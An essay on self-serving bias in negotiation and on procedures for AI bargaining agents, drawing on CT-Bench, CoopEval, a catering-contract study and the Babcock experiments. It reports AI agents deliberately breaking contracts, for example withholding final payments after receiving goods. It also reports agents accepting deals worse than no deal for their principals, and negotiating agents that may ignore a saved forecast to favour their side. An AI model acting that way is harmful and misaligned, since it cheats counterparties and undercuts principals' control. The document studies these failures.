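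Now suppose that a large order arrives before they choose, and both agents learn that the project will bring in $120,000. A would now get $10,000 more from proportional shares, and B would get $10,000 more from repaying the stakes. A's agent can reasonably argue that profit should be divided in proportion to the money each company risked, and B's agent can argue just as reasonably that the project needed both companies equally. Their dispute over money becomes a dispute over which rule to use, much as the lottery-ticket players each argued for the principle that paid them more.

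Repaying the stakes also leaves open whether an agent can lose more than its stake. If the project brings in only $20,000, the formula gives A $30,000 and B minus $10,000, so B would lose its stake and owe A another $10,000. If the agents never discussed this, they will have to settle it when both know which answer suits them.

The agents therefore need to choose the rule and test it on extreme cases while they are still uncertain how it will affect each side. Someone setting up the talks can arrange this by having the agents agree on a rule before they receive the files that reveal whom it favours, which resembles choosing principles behind a veil of ignorance. This is easier with language models than with company directors, who already know their own business, but it fails if the principal's instructions reveal whom the rule favours.

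### How agents negotiate the terms

In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) let agents write their own rules before a game. In their benchmark, CT-Bench, two players cross a four-by-four board and use a chip of the matching colour for each square. One player starts with 14 red chips and the other with 14 blue ones, so they often need each other's chips. A player who reaches the goal earns 20 points plus 5 for each leftover chip. Otherwise, the player earns nothing.

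The 80 boards vary in how much the players depend on each other. Both players can finish alone on 20 boards, neither can on another 20, and only the red player can on the remaining 40, which are asymmetric. Six models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 4 Maverick, each played against a copy of itself. All six are now old. Most played each board only once per condition, so differences between individual models are uncertain.

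Before moving, the players had up to eight turns to negotiate a contract. In the coded version, they agreed which squares each would pay for on the other's behalf. A separate model turned the agreement into a list, and the software made the payments. Players accepted a contract 86 percent of the time, averaged over the different kinds of contract. The coded version raised their joint score from 77 to 89 percent of the maximum.

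On the asymmetric boards, the coded contract raised the score of the weaker player, blue, by 68 percent and made no significant difference to the red player's. Both players did better than they could have done alone in only 6 percent of asymmetric games with the coded contract, and in none without a contract, whichever model was playing. A party that gains nothing from a rule has no reason to accept it, so a principal in the red player's position could reasonably tell its agent to refuse the contract.

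How even a contract was also depended on what it covered. In another version, players promised each other points for reaching the goal. On asymmetric boards, 39 percent of these contracts gave points to only one player. When players bargained over squares instead, 49 percent of contracts on the same boards gave both players an equal number. Wyse and colleagues suggest that models fall back on balanced terms for squares because a favourable deal is hard to work out while also planning a new path. Points are easy to count, which makes it easier to bargain for an advantage.

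A further test with GPT-4.1 supports this. In asymmetric contracts over points, the red player secured a net 12.9 points when both players could see each other's chips, position and best path, and 5.1 when this information was hidden. In contracts over squares, the difference was in the same direction but was not statistically significant. This is the closest direct evidence that agents bargain harder over terms when they can compute what the terms are worth. However, the test hid only the other player's situation. The red player always knew that it could finish alone, so the experiment did not test agents that were ignorant of their own advantage.

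Claude Haiku 4.5 appealed to fairness in 74 percent of its contract negotiations, compared with 39 percent for the other models, and it accepted the smallest share of contracts, 67 percent. This fits the idea that fairness arguments get in the way of agreement, but one model is not enough to establish the link. The board game also has no disputed facts, so it cannot be used to test whether players interpret such facts in a self-serving way.

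### Exact rules and the cases they miss

A vague agreement can be worse than none. In another version of CT-Bench, the players' conversation served as the contract, and a judge model read it at every move to decide whether the agreement applied. On boards where neither player could finish alone, both finished in 46 percent of these games, compared with 61 percent of games without a contract and 79 percent of games with the coded contract.

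The judge made only 3 errors in 1,155 approved moves, so it was not the problem. Both kinds of contract covered about 2.6 squares per game, but the two players needed four chips from each other in total, so they still had to trade for the rest. They proposed an average of 3.0 further deals per game with the coded contract, but only 1.4 with the conversational one. When players with the conversational contract declined to trade, they cited it 94 percent of the time, as if a partial agreement had covered everything. Listing what the agreement leaves open might prevent this mistake, and the coded format may have worked partly because it made the gaps visible.

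Newer models also leave gaps in their contracts. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol negotiate an eleven-week catering contract. In the harder versions, ingredient prices changed, some supplies never arrived and others spoiled. The agents agreed in 159 of 162 negotiations, but none of the contracts included a clause covering delivery shortfalls. The agents added such clauses when told to, but this had little effect on the chance that the contract could be kept.

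Although the agents often reached agreement, in about 15 percent of cases an agent accepted a contract that left its principal worse off than no deal. In one of the most unpredictable versions, only three of the nine pairings of models produced contracts that benefited both sides on average.

A procedure can also set the format of the talks without setting the terms of the deal. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* describes a framework in which agents must send offers and acceptances in a set format, and software can check each message against the rules before passing it on. Two small Llama models divided 100 units of each of two goods. Each agent valued a different good twice as highly as the other, so the best deal gave each agent all of the good it preferred. Splitting both goods evenly achieved only 75 percent of the possible value.

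With the set format, both models reached agreement in all 30 trials per condition. Free conversation had already produced agreement in 93 to 97 percent of trials, after the correction for missed acceptances, so there was little room to improve. The successful deals still fell short of the best possible. The smaller model's rose only from 75 percent of the possible value to 78 percent with checking, and the larger model's from 76 to 83 percent.

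*Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* also covers auctions in which the winner pays the second-highest bid. Under that rule, bidders can't do better than to bid what the item is worth to them. The larger model did this in all 30 auctions, but the smaller one did it in only one. The item always went to the bidder who valued it most, so no one could have detected the difference from the outcomes alone. A company that chooses a procedure because it rewards honesty still needs to check how its own model behaves under it. A procedure can also be harder to follow with more parties. When three agents had to agree on an identical division of five tasks, they succeeded in 1 of 24 trials, though the researchers suspected their set-up was partly to blame.

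### Keeping the agreement

A rule agreed in advance is useful only if the losing side follows it. Sajja and colleagues tested whether AI agents keep agreements, separately from negotiation, using 180 contracts the researchers had generated. The agents were told to maximise their own payoff and played against a program that kept the contract as long as they did. They broke it first in 16 to 90 percent of games, depending on the model and its role.

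GPT-5.6 Sol broke the contract at the highest rate, when playing the customer. It typically waited until it had received all the goods and then withheld the final payment. Claude Opus 5 broke the contract in 42 percent of its games as a supplier. In one game, it delivered on time at first, then stopped because the ingredients would cost more than the remaining payments. A program designed to comply broke the contract in 2.8 percent of games in the same role.

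Agents broke their contracts at similar rates whether a compliant supplier would have had a 55 percent or a 95 percent chance of meeting the terms, so the difficulty of the contracts does not explain the breaches. In a preliminary analysis of the agents' written reasoning, 93.6 percent of customers' breaches appeared deliberate, compared with 55.6 percent of suppliers', so many of the suppliers' breaches may have been mistakes.

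The players in CT-Bench were also unreliable when nothing enforced their promises. During the game, they could promise to pay for each other's later moves. Without a contract, they broke 32 percent of these promises on average, from 1 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94 percent for Qwen-3-30B, although some had no chips left. With a coded contract, the software made the agreed payments automatically, but the players still broke 29 percent of their promises outside it, not noticeably fewer than without a contract.

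### Enforcement without a sense of obligation

People often stick to a procedure because they feel bound by their agreement or don't want to look inconsistent. An AI agent may have neither motive. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared several arrangements that could make cooperation worthwhile for agents that care only about their own points.

They used four games in which each player gains by letting the others down, but everyone does better if all cooperate. One was a prisoner's dilemma in which two cooperating players get 2 points each and two defecting players get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets nothing. If the players sign a contract under which a lone defector must give the other player 2 points, cooperating earns 2 points whatever the other player does, and defecting earns 1, so even a selfish player will cooperate.

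A mediator can achieve much the same without transferring points between players. Here, a mediator is a third party that follows a published plan and plays for anyone who delegates to it. It might cooperate if both players delegate, but defect if only one does, so that delegating carries no risk of exploitation. In the experiment, the agents designed their own contracts and mediators, voted on them, and then played with the option of using the winning proposal.

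The six agents ran on GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two settings of Gemini 3 Flash, all since superseded. With no added arrangement, their payoffs averaged 7 percent on a scale where 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 100 percent is the payoff when everyone cooperates. Showing players their partners' past behaviour, with new partners each round, raised the average to between 23 and 32 percent. The average was 59 percent with repeated play against the same partner, 70 percent with mediation and 80 percent with contracts.

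The agents rarely had trouble agreeing on a proposal. In most of the games, at least one proposal won everyone's approval 70 to 90 percent of the time, so a group often needed only one agent that could draft a good contract. Mediation did worse than contracts partly because GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate to the mediator that had won the vote.

In their written reasoning, the agents mostly discussed their own payoff and the other players' likely strategies, and almost never mentioned social norms or a dislike of inequality. This is weak evidence about what caused their choices, since they were instructed to maximise their points and written reasoning can leave out the real cause. But the contract in the prisoner's dilemma works for any player that prefers 2 points to 1, so it did not depend on the agents having a sense of obligation.

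An enforced contract can still be a bad one. Under contracts, Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning averaged 114 percent on the same scale, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 56 percent, though its results varied widely between games, and GPT-4o averaged 45 percent. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes too generous. If an agent signs an overly generous contract, enforcement would bind its principal to it.

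Instructions can partly replace enforcement. In the catering study, telling agents not to break the contract first, or that they would deal with the same partner again, cut breaches to between 2.8 and 13.1 percent. These instructions also cost the agents money, and suppliers given both earned much less than the program designed to comply. A principal can instruct its own agent this way but cannot make the other side do the same. Two companies that do not trust each other would be safer depositing the money in advance and having software apply the formula.

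That works only if software can compute the answer. It can divide the proceeds of a joint project, but it cannot determine a motorcycle's speed from conflicting witness accounts. For disputes like that, the parties can agree in advance only on a neutral third party to decide.

AI agents therefore do not need human motives to keep to a procedure, provided that something enforces it. They also do not need those motives to choose a procedure if neither agent can tell whom it will favour, but this second claim is an inference. In CT-Bench and CoopEval, the agents already knew their own positions when they negotiated the terms, and neither study measured whether a prior agreement prevented impasses over disputed facts.

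## Assessing the dispute before roles are assigned

*Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), by Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein, Samuel Issacharoff and Colin Camerer, reports an experiment that tested whether biased forecasts cause impasses or merely accompany them. The experiment relied on the fact that people cannot favour their own side before they have one. To show how wasteful disputes can be, the paper cites a study of asbestos suits in which only 37 cents of every dollar the two sides spent reached the plaintiffs.

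### Two orders of events

Every pair bargained over the accident case. According to Autor's lecture notes, the pairs differed only in when they learned who would be the plaintiff and who the defendant. Early-role pairs learned their roles, read the case materials, predicted the judge's award, wrote down a fair settlement and then bargained. Late-role pairs read the same materials, predicted the award and wrote down a fair settlement first, and learned their roles just before they bargained.

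In the experiment by Babcock and colleagues, pairs who learned their roles before assessing the dispute reached an impasse more often than pairs who learned them afterward. Later accounts usually quote impasse rates of about 28 percent and 6 percent, respectively, though these second-hand figures are less certain than the direction of the effect. Babcock and colleagues concluded that self-serving bias causes impasse.

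Stubborn people should be equally common among pairs who learned their roles early and pairs who learned them late, so stubbornness, the rival explanation for the earlier correlations, cannot explain why one group settled more than the other. The stakes, fees and facts cannot explain it either, because they were the same for everyone. All the pairs also knew their roles by the time they bargained and had strong reason to want a good result.

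Assigning roles after people forecast the award keeps their errors from depending on which side they are on, but it does not make the forecasts accurate. If two people make forecasts and a coin toss then decides who is the plaintiff, the plaintiff's forecast is equally likely to be the higher or the lower one. The expectation gap therefore averages zero across many pairs, although it can be large for any one pair.

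For a rough estimate of how much this could matter, suppose that gaps follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of about $20,000, as in the comparison group of the 1997 experiment. With that group's average gap of $21,783, about 34 percent of pairs would have no settlement zone at the third bid, when a settlement still saves $30,000 in fees. If the average gap fell to zero with the same spread, the figure would be about 7 percent. Random errors alone would keep those pairs apart, as in Priest and Klein's model.

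### Where the bias enters

The effect of timing suggests that at least some of the bias arose before bargaining, while people were reading and judging the file. If it had arisen only during bargaining, both groups would have been equally biased. Autor adds that the timing of roles no longer seems to affect settlement once the analysis controls for how far apart a pair's perceptions were. This is what one would expect if timing affected settlement only through those perceptions. It is weaker evidence than the comparison between the groups, because the researchers randomised the timing and not the perceptions.

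A 1954 study, which Babcock and colleagues recount, also found that people see the same events differently depending on their side. Albert Hastorf and Hadley Cantril asked Princeton and Dartmouth students to count the infractions in a rough football game between their universities. Students from each university counted more infractions by the opposing team than that team's own supporters did.

However, the late-role pairs both read the file and wrote down an estimate before learning their roles. Autor's statement of the hypothesis is that people find it easier to read information in a biased way than to change an unbiased estimate they have already made. On that account, the written estimate protects negotiators from bias after roles are assigned. Another group could separate the two effects by reading the file without a role, learning their roles and only then making an estimate. If that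 group had a large gap, reading without a role would not be enough.

Paese and Yonker (2001), in *Toward a Better Understanding of Egocentric Fairness Judgments in Negotiation*, also pointed out that selective encoding, in which people take in mainly the background facts that suit their side, might largely explain the bias in previous experiments, but those experiments could not show how much of the bias it explained. In the 1995 experiment, each person rated, after bargaining, how important a judge would find 16 arguments, eight for each side, on a scale from 0 to 10. But people who have just spent half an hour arguing may rate an argument highly because they used it, so the ratings cannot show how they weighed the facts when they first read the file.

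Konow (2005), in *Blind Spots*, found that people were less biased and agreed more closely about what is fair when they had less personal stake and more information. The benefit of information seems to contradict the teachers' salary experiment, in which pairs who received an extra page of background were less likely to settle at the midpoint. Both findings can be right if information helps people who have little at stake, while those with more at stake interpret it in their own favour.

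### The replication, and disputes outside the laboratory

Svenja Hippel and Sven Hoeppner repeated the 1995 experiment in a computer laboratory. *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining* (2019) describes their results as largely in line with the original, which makes it less likely that the effect of assigning roles late was a fluke of one sample. Because the match was not complete, it is safer to rely on the direction of the original effect than on its exact size.

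Delaying the assignment of roles is hard to do with people in real disputes. A motorcyclist hit by a car knows which side he is on before he reads any witness statements, and his lawyer usually does too, because the client hands over the file. A firm could ask a colleague to read the file without saying whom the firm represents, but that colleague would then have to stay out of the case or become an advocate too. For people, the experiment is therefore mainly useful for showing what causes impasses.

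Software agents do not have the same difficulty. A company can start a fresh instance of a language model, meaning a new session with no record of earlier ones, and give it the file without saying who is asking. The instance can record an estimate and stop. A second instance then receives the role, the file and the estimate, and negotiates. This requires only one extra run, and the same model has in effect read the case before learning its side.

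If the agent assessing the dispute has not been given a role, it has no role cue to resist. Giving one agent its role and telling it to be objective would be simpler, but studies with people give little reason to trust that instruction. *Role Induced Bias in Court* (Engel and Glöckner, 2014) describes an unpublished experiment by Simon, Stenstrom and Read in which participants investigated a cheating case on behalf of either a university or the accused student. Although participants were told to be fair and objective, their assigned role still biased their judgments and produced coherence shifts.

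### A two-stage procedure for agents

Each side can carry out the following steps on its own, without the other's consent.

1. Assemble the file and remove anything that shows who commissioned the work, such as a cover letter, a folder name or notes from the client's lawyers.
2. Start a fresh instance with no memory of the client and no goal except accuracy. Ask it to forecast the award, give a range and list the facts that support the forecast.
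3. Repeat this with several fresh instances, changing the order of the two sides' evidence, and take the median forecast.
4. Save the forecast and its reasons where the negotiating agent can read them but cannot alter them.
5. Start the negotiating instance. Give it the role, the principal's instructions, the file and the saved forecast, and tell it to work out its minimum or maximum from that forecast.
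6. If new evidence arrives during the talks, send it to a new instance that does not know the role, and replace the saved forecast only with the result.

Suppose that the plaintiff's company in the accident case runs five such readings and gets $28,000, $31,000, $33,000, $36,000 and $42,000. It records the median, $33,000. The defendant's company gets $22,000, $27,000, $30,000, $32,000 and $39,000, and records $30,000. Suppose also that agents told their side before reading would have forecast $45,000 for the plaintiff and $23,000 for the defendant. The table shows the resulting settlement zones, given that each side saves $5,000 for every period of fees it avoids.

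| Who uses the procedure | Plaintiff's forecast | Defendant's forecast | Zone with five periods of fees avoidable | Zone with one period avoidable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side | $45,000 | $23,000 | $20,000 to $48,000 | none |
| Plaintiff only | $33,000 | $23,000 | $8,000 to $48,000 | $28,000 exactly |
| Both sides | $33,000 | $30,000 | $8,000 to $55,000 | $28,000 to $35,000 |

In this invented case, most of the benefit comes late in the talks, when few fees are left to save and a $22,000 gap leaves no room for a deal.

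The middle row matters to a principal who doubts that the other side will also use the procedure. Using it alone lowers the plaintiff's minimum at the first bid from $20,000 to $8,000. If $33,000 is the better forecast, $8,000 is what the plaintiff can expect to keep after all five rounds of fees, so the lower minimum is not a concession, though it can look like one. An agent with the higher minimum would turn down $15,000 at the start and, if the talks then failed, could expect to end up with about half as much. The company should still keep its forecast private and tell its agent that a minimum is not an opening offer.

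The human experiment tested the central part of the procedure, reading and forecasting before learning the role. Removing clues from the file, averaging several readings and sending new evidence to a reader without a role are precautions inferred from how the remedy is supposed to work. The handover in step 5 is also an inference, and it differs from the experiment in an important way. The late-role subjects negotiated with estimates they had made themselves, whereas a negotiating instance receives another instance's estimate and has no reason to be attached to it.

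In an alternative closer to the original, a single instance reads the file and records its forecast, and the company then reveals the agent's role in the same session. The agent can still see its own reasoning while it bargains, which may make the forecast harder to dismiss. Separate sessions, however, let the company check the forecast before any negotiator sees it. Neither version appears to have a published test on pairs of agents, so someone setting up many negotiations would do well to try both.

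### How the procedure can fail

The most likely failure is that the reader works out which side it is on. If a file contains one company's internal emails but only formal letters from the other, the reader can easily tell who supplied it. To check for this, a developer can take 40 files, half prepared for plaintiffs and half for defendants, and ask a fresh instance to guess the client in each. Random guessing would give about 20 correct answers. Thirty or more would happen by chance only about one time in a thousand, so that result would show that the files still contain clues.

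Passing this check does not prove that the clues are gone, because a model's forecast may respond to wording even when the model cannot name the client. The developer can test a suspected clue more directly by changing it and seeing whether the forecast changes. For example, one version could have the plaintiff's name on the cover page and another the defendant's, with the same evidence in both.

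An agent's memory can reveal which side it is on even when the case file does not. Many agents keep notes between sessions or search a store of past documents, and an agent that can read last month's strategy memo already knows its side. The instance that reads the file therefore needs its own account with no access to those notes or documents. For the same reason, the negotiating agent should not update the forecast itself. After several rounds of arguing that the car driver was careless, its session is full of its own arguments for one side, and it would read a new witness statement alongside them.

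A reader without a role can also be misled if its principal wrote the file. In the experiments, both sides read the same 27 pages, but two companies that prepare separate files will each tend to include what helps them. If the plaintiff's file leaves out a witness who thought the motorcycle was speeding, an honest reader may forecast $50,000, while the defendant's reader, whose file includes the witness, may forecast $25,000. Neither reader is biased, but their forecasts differ by as much as biased readings might.

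The company can detect part of this by having one fresh instance read the company's file and another read the same file together with whatever the other side has disclosed. If the second instance's forecast is much lower than the first's, the file is one-sided. A shared file approved by both companies would be better, but they would have to negotiate what goes in it. The accident case also leaves out the relationship between a negotiator and the client. Babcock and colleagues list such agency relationships among the complications that might interact with the bias in ways their data could not show. Every language-model agent has a principal, and a principal who has already promised the board $60,000 may overrule a forecast of $33,000.

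Finally, the negotiating instance may read the saved forecast and then ignore it. It still has the file, a role and usually an instruction to do well for its client, so it can build a new, more favourable forecast. The developer can easily measure this by asking for the instance's own forecast after it learns its role and comparing that with the saved one. If the saved forecast is $33,000 and the instance now expects $47,000, learning the role has shifted the forecast by $14,000 and the procedure has failed.

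Software can limit the damage by calculating the agent's minimum outside the model. With one period of fees still avoidable, a forecast of $33,000 implies a minimum of $28,000. If the plaintiff's agent is about to incur that last fee by refusing $30,000, the software can stop it and ask the principal. It should not step in at earlier refusals, because an agent may have good reason to hold out for a bigger share while there is still time.

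### Choosing a rule without knowing one's side

When no judge will rule on the dispute, the agents have no award to forecast and must decide what would be fair. The philosopher John Rawls proposed a way to choose principles of justice that uses the same idea as assigning roles late. In his original position, people choose the principles of their society behind a veil of ignorance. They know general facts about economics and psychology but not their own class, talents, religion or idea of a good life, so they cannot pick principles to suit themselves. Rawls argued that they would choose equal basic liberties and fair equality of opportunity, and would allow economic inequalities only if they benefited the worst off.

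Parties who do not know which side they will be on can still disagree about which rule is fair. The economist John Harsanyi showed that someone with an equal chance of being anybody, who maximises expected utility, would choose a utilitarian rule. Suppose two drivers face a combined loss of $100,000, and each is equally likely to be found more at fault. One rule splits the loss equally, and the other makes the more careless driver pay all of it. Either rule costs each driver $50,000 on average. An agent that cares only about the average cost will be indifferent between the rules, while a cautious agent will prefer the equal split.

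The wording of the veil of ignorance can change which rule an agent prefers. Suppose a repair programme is worth $10,000 to each of nine customers and costs the manufacturer $80,000. An agent told that it is equally likely to be any of the ten parties expects to gain $1,000 from the programme. An agent told that it has a 50% chance of being the manufacturer and a 50% chance of being one of the customers expects to lose $35,000. Two companies that want their agents to choose a rule this way should therefore agree on the probabilities and on how much weight to give risk before either agent starts.

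Neuman (2026) argues in *Justice After Identity* that language models may be better suited to the original position than people are. A wealthy person who imagines not knowing their wealth still has a lifetime of experience as a wealthy person, whereas a language model has no single biography to set aside and its training text describes many kinds of lives. Neuman calls this standpoint a "view from everywhere".

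He also gives reasons to distrust it. A model that sounds impartial may be reasoning from general principles, or it may be averaging the opinions in its training text, repeating the outlook of educated professional writers, or using the language of fairness that its developers rewarded in later training. The same doubt applies to the forecasts in the two-stage procedure. If both companies use the same model and it tends to overvalue injury claims, their forecasts will be close together but too high. The agents will probably settle, and the defendant will pay too much.

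Neuman proposes to tell these explanations apart by comparing a model's judgments when it has no assigned identity, when it has one, and when it knows only that it could occupy any position. He suggests using invented groups, because familiar labels may lead a model to repeat a conventional political answer. He would also reverse familiar positions, making a historically dominant group the poorest, to see whether the model helps whichever group is worst off. The abstract refers to data comparing people with models, but the draft describes these tests without reporting results. Researchers could adapt the design to negotiation, but there is no evidence yet in the draft that a veil makes two agents choose the same rule or keep to it once they learn their sides.

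## Listing the weaknesses of one's own case

A consider-the-opposite prompt is meant for negotiators who already know their side, as people in a real dispute usually do. They write down reasons their own judgment may be wrong, such as the weaknesses of their case. In the 1997 experiment, Babcock and colleagues gave this task to some of the pairs bargaining over the accident case, and those pairs failed to settle far less often than the others. Later studies with law students and lawyers found weaker effects on other measures.

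### The 1997 experiment

The subjects were 98 MBA students, 70 at the University of Chicago and 28 at the University of Pennsylvania. They formed 49 pairs, of which 23 received the prompt and 26 bargained without it. Students who received the prompt learned their role, read the file, listed the weaknesses of their own case, forecast the judge's award and then bargained.

In the published wording, the researchers told students that disputants often neglect the weaknesses in their own case and are then surprised by the ruling. They said plaintiffs often receive less than they expect and defendants often have to pay more. Then they asked each student to think carefully and "list the weaknesses in your own case".

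That wording leaves out the prompt's first paragraph, which Frenkel and Stark (2015) reprint from the original case materials in *Improving Lawyers' Judgment*. In it, the researchers told students that plaintiffs' answers in earlier experiments were typically $20,000 higher than defendants', and that pairs who differed a lot were more likely to end up in court and pay legal costs because each side held out for what it sincerely thought was fair. The students received a warning about the bias and a reason not to hold out, as well as a task. Frenkel and Stark call the text highly suggestive and think this may have contributed to its success. In the original researchers' earlier work, a warning without a task had no effect, so the first paragraph is unlikely to explain the whole effect, but it may have strengthened it.

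| | No list (26 pairs) | List (23 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs that settled | 65% | 96% |
| Average number of periods to settle | 4.08 | 2.39 |
| Average joint legal costs | $27,308 | $13,478 |
| Average expectation gap | $21,783 | $4,676 |

All four differences are statistically significant, but the experiment was too small to estimate the effect on settlement precisely. Nine of the 26 pairs without a list failed to settle, compared with one of the 23 pairs with a list. The difference is about 30 percentage points, with a rough 95 percent confidence interval of 10 to 50 points.

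The estimate for the expectation gap is just as imprecise. The reported standard errors imply that the list reduced the gap by between $3,000 and $31,000. The estimated remaining gap of $4,676 is consistent with no bias, but also with a true gap of about $15,000, as large as the one the 1993 study found in people who had no remedy.

The list seems to have prevented impasses more than it sped up the other negotiations. The average number of periods to settlement counts each pair that never settled as taking seven. Excluding those pairs, the published figures imply that settlement took about 2.5 periods without a list and 2.2 with one. This comparison may understate the gain in speed, because some slow pairs that had the list might not have settled at all without it.

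### An effect beyond the forecasts

Among pairs who were not asked to list the weaknesses of their own case, those with a larger expectation gap took longer to settle. Babcock and colleagues found no such relationship among pairs who were asked. They concluded that the prompt both reduced disagreement about the award and made the remaining disagreement less of an obstacle to settling.

Listing weaknesses moved the average gap between the plaintiff's and defendant's predicted awards close to zero, but it did not make individual pairs agree. The standard errors imply that the gaps had a standard deviation of about $29,000 with a list, compared with $20,000 without one. In some pairs that listed weaknesses, the defendant expected a much higher award than the plaintiff did, which makes settlement easier, but in others the plaintiff was still far more optimistic.

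If the gaps followed a bell curve, the list would have cut the share of pairs with no settlement zone at the third bid from about 34 percent to about 19 percent. Better forecasts should therefore have prevented some impasses, but probably not enough to leave only one impasse among 23 pairs. Luck may explain part of the difference, since a group this small could easily have had two or three more impasses.

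Several things could explain why disagreement mattered less. Someone who has just written down four problems with their own case may be less confident in the same forecast, and so less willing to risk $5,000 in fees on it. They may also be slower to take a low offer as an insult. Or the first paragraph of the prompt may have persuaded students that holding out was a mistake. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because every student who made a list also read the warning.

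Babcock and colleagues also acknowledge that subjects may have picked up cues about how the researcher expected them to behave. The subjects were bargaining for points towards a grade, which gave them a reason to pursue a good result rather than meet the researcher's expectations. This makes mere compliance less likely, although a student could also have read the prompt as useful advice on how to earn those points.

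### Where the idea came from

Psychologists had already used similar tasks to reduce other errors. Babcock and colleagues cite a 1980 experiment by Asher Koriat, Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff, in which people became less overconfident about their answers after listing arguments against those answers. In a 1984 experiment by Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston, telling people to consider the opposite stopped them from interpreting new evidence to suit their existing views.

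Koriat and his co-authors thought that overconfidence came partly from neglecting contrary evidence, and that people would judge better if that evidence were more prominent. People can neglect evidence without wanting a particular conclusion. A plaintiff who reads the file for facts in her favour may not think about the facts against her until someone asks. Listing weaknesses could therefore reduce bias caused by either motivated reasoning or a coherence shift, so its success does not show which of them is the cause.

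According to Frenkel and Stark, people benefit more from considering alternatives when they think up the alternatives themselves than when someone hands them the same ones to evaluate, and more when they imagine them in detail. But when researchers asked for as many as ten alternative outcomes, people found the task hard and became more biased, perhaps because they took the difficulty as a sign that there was little to be said for the other outcomes.

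The effect has not appeared consistently across studies. Frenkel and Stark describe a dissertation that repeated the 1984 experiment and found a significant effect on opinions about technology in education but not on opinions about capital punishment. In another study, considering less favourable outcomes made people less optimistic about others but not about themselves.

### Law students, lawyers and legal advisers

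Stark and Milyavsky (2019), in *Towards a Better Understanding of Lawyers' Judgmental Biases in Client Representation*, gave 468 students from twelve American law schools an updated version of the accident case. The students acted as lawyers for one side and worked online, unsupervised. All sums were 50 percent higher than in the original, so the plaintiff claimed $150,000. Half the students received the 1997 prompt, minus one sentence that the researchers thought too suggestive.

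Each student estimated how much the judge would award and said what settlement would be fair, regardless of the award.

| Plaintiff lawyers' average minus defence lawyers' average | No list | List |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast of the award | $8,172 | −$3,065 |
| Fair settlement | $16,351 | $15,684 |

Listing weaknesses removed the bias in forecasts but barely changed the bias in fairness judgments. The difference between the two effects was statistically significant, but the improvement in forecasts is less certain on its own. Based on the reported errors, it was roughly $11,000, with a 95 percent interval that just includes zero, partly because law students who made no list were only slightly biased to begin with.

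So a negotiator with an accurate forecast may still refuse a good offer because it seems unjust. Whether that happened here is unknown, because the study did not include the classroom negotiations that followed. The 1997 article doesn't settle the question either, because it reports the list's effect on forecasts but not on judgments of fairness.

Stark and Milyavsky also measured how much each student disliked ambiguity and wanted a firm answer. Students with a stronger need for a firm answer were more biased, but listing weaknesses helped them about as much as it helped the others.

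Listing weaknesses did not help practising lawyers judge their cases. In *Insightful or Wishful*, Goodman-Delahunty, Granhag and colleagues (2010) asked 481 American litigators to choose a real case that they expected to go to trial within a year, name the minimum result that would count as a win, and estimate their chance of achieving it. Some first listed reasons why they might fail. When the cases ended, the lawyers proved overconfident overall, and the estimates of those who had listed reasons matched their actual success rates no more closely than the others' did. According to UCI News' *Lawyers tend to be overconfident about case outcomes, study finds*, lawyers who put their chances at 86 to 100 percent met their goals only 70 percent of the time.

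Frenkel and Stark object that the comparison group also listed reasons, only later. In that group, only the lawyers interviewed by telephone did so, and they gave their estimates first, so the lists could not have influenced those estimates. Those who filled in the questionnaire at training seminars listed none. A more serious problem is that the researchers could not control the order in which seminar participants answered. Some lawyers who were supposed to list reasons first may have written down their estimate before thinking of any. The researchers recruited most of the lawyers at seminars, so this could have hidden a modest effect.

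Jeklic (2023), in *Can you trust your lawyer's call?*, found a result between these two. Among 166 participants acting as legal advisers on identical facts, claimants' advisers expected awards 69 percent higher than defendants' advisers did. Both groups also found their own side's arguments 30 percent more convincing. Jeklic tried warning people about the bias, having them consider the other party's perspective, and dialectical bootstrapping, in which people assume their first estimate is wrong, make a second one and combine the two. These reduced the bias but did not eliminate it. Only dialectical bootstrapping closely resembles listing weaknesses, so the study is indirect evidence about the list.

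### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement arises because the studies measured different things. Listing weaknesses improved forecasts of a judge's award in both studies that used the accident case, but it did not improve judgments of fairness in the one study that reported them separately. The litigators instead estimated their chance of reaching a goal that they had chosen and could still work towards.

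Listing weaknesses may also help less when the negotiator already knows the case well. An MBA student who has just read 27 pages of case materials has probably overlooked some awkward facts, and making the list brings them to mind. A litigator who has worked on a case for months has already seen those facts in the other side's filings and prepared replies to them, so listing them again adds little.

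Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues suggest instead that lawyers resist correction more strongly when they have a real stake in the outcome. Their study cannot separate this effect from familiarity, since the lawyers also had long experience of the case. A language-model agent may respond better than a lawyer if a personal stake is the obstacle. But if the obstacle is prepared replies, listing weaknesses should work when the agent has just read the file and fail after twenty rounds of arguing.

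Based on the evidence from people, listing the weaknesses of one's own case will probably moderate forecasts made soon after a first reading. Only one experiment, with 49 pairs, supports the claim that it also prevents impasses. A Scientific American article on Loewenstein's research reports only that it "helped a bit" when both sides listed the holes in their own case.

### Considering the other side's view

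Negotiators can also try to see the dispute as the other side sees it, which is a different task from looking for weaknesses in their own case. A plaintiff can list the gaps in her medical evidence without thinking about what the driver wants or believes, and she can understand the driver's fear of a large payment without changing her forecast.

Stark and Milyavsky suggest that perspective-taking might correct the fairness judgments that listing weaknesses did not change. They give the example of a defence lawyer who suspects the plaintiff of inventing his injuries because he waited two months to see a doctor. The lawyer could try to think of an innocent reason for the delay. They cite earlier studies in which perspective-taking reduced self-serving views about fair pay and about who had contributed most to a group project.

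*When Perspective Taking Increases Taking*, a 2006 paper by Nicholas Epley, Eugene Caruso and Max Bazerman, describes how people who consider others' views may form more moderate opinions about fair shares and yet behave more selfishly. A plausible reason is that someone who imagines a rival's position expects the rival to take as much as possible, and decides to take first. In a negotiation, both sides could then describe a fair settlement in similar terms while making more aggressive offers. Tests of perspective-taking therefore need to measure offers and settlements as well as opinions.

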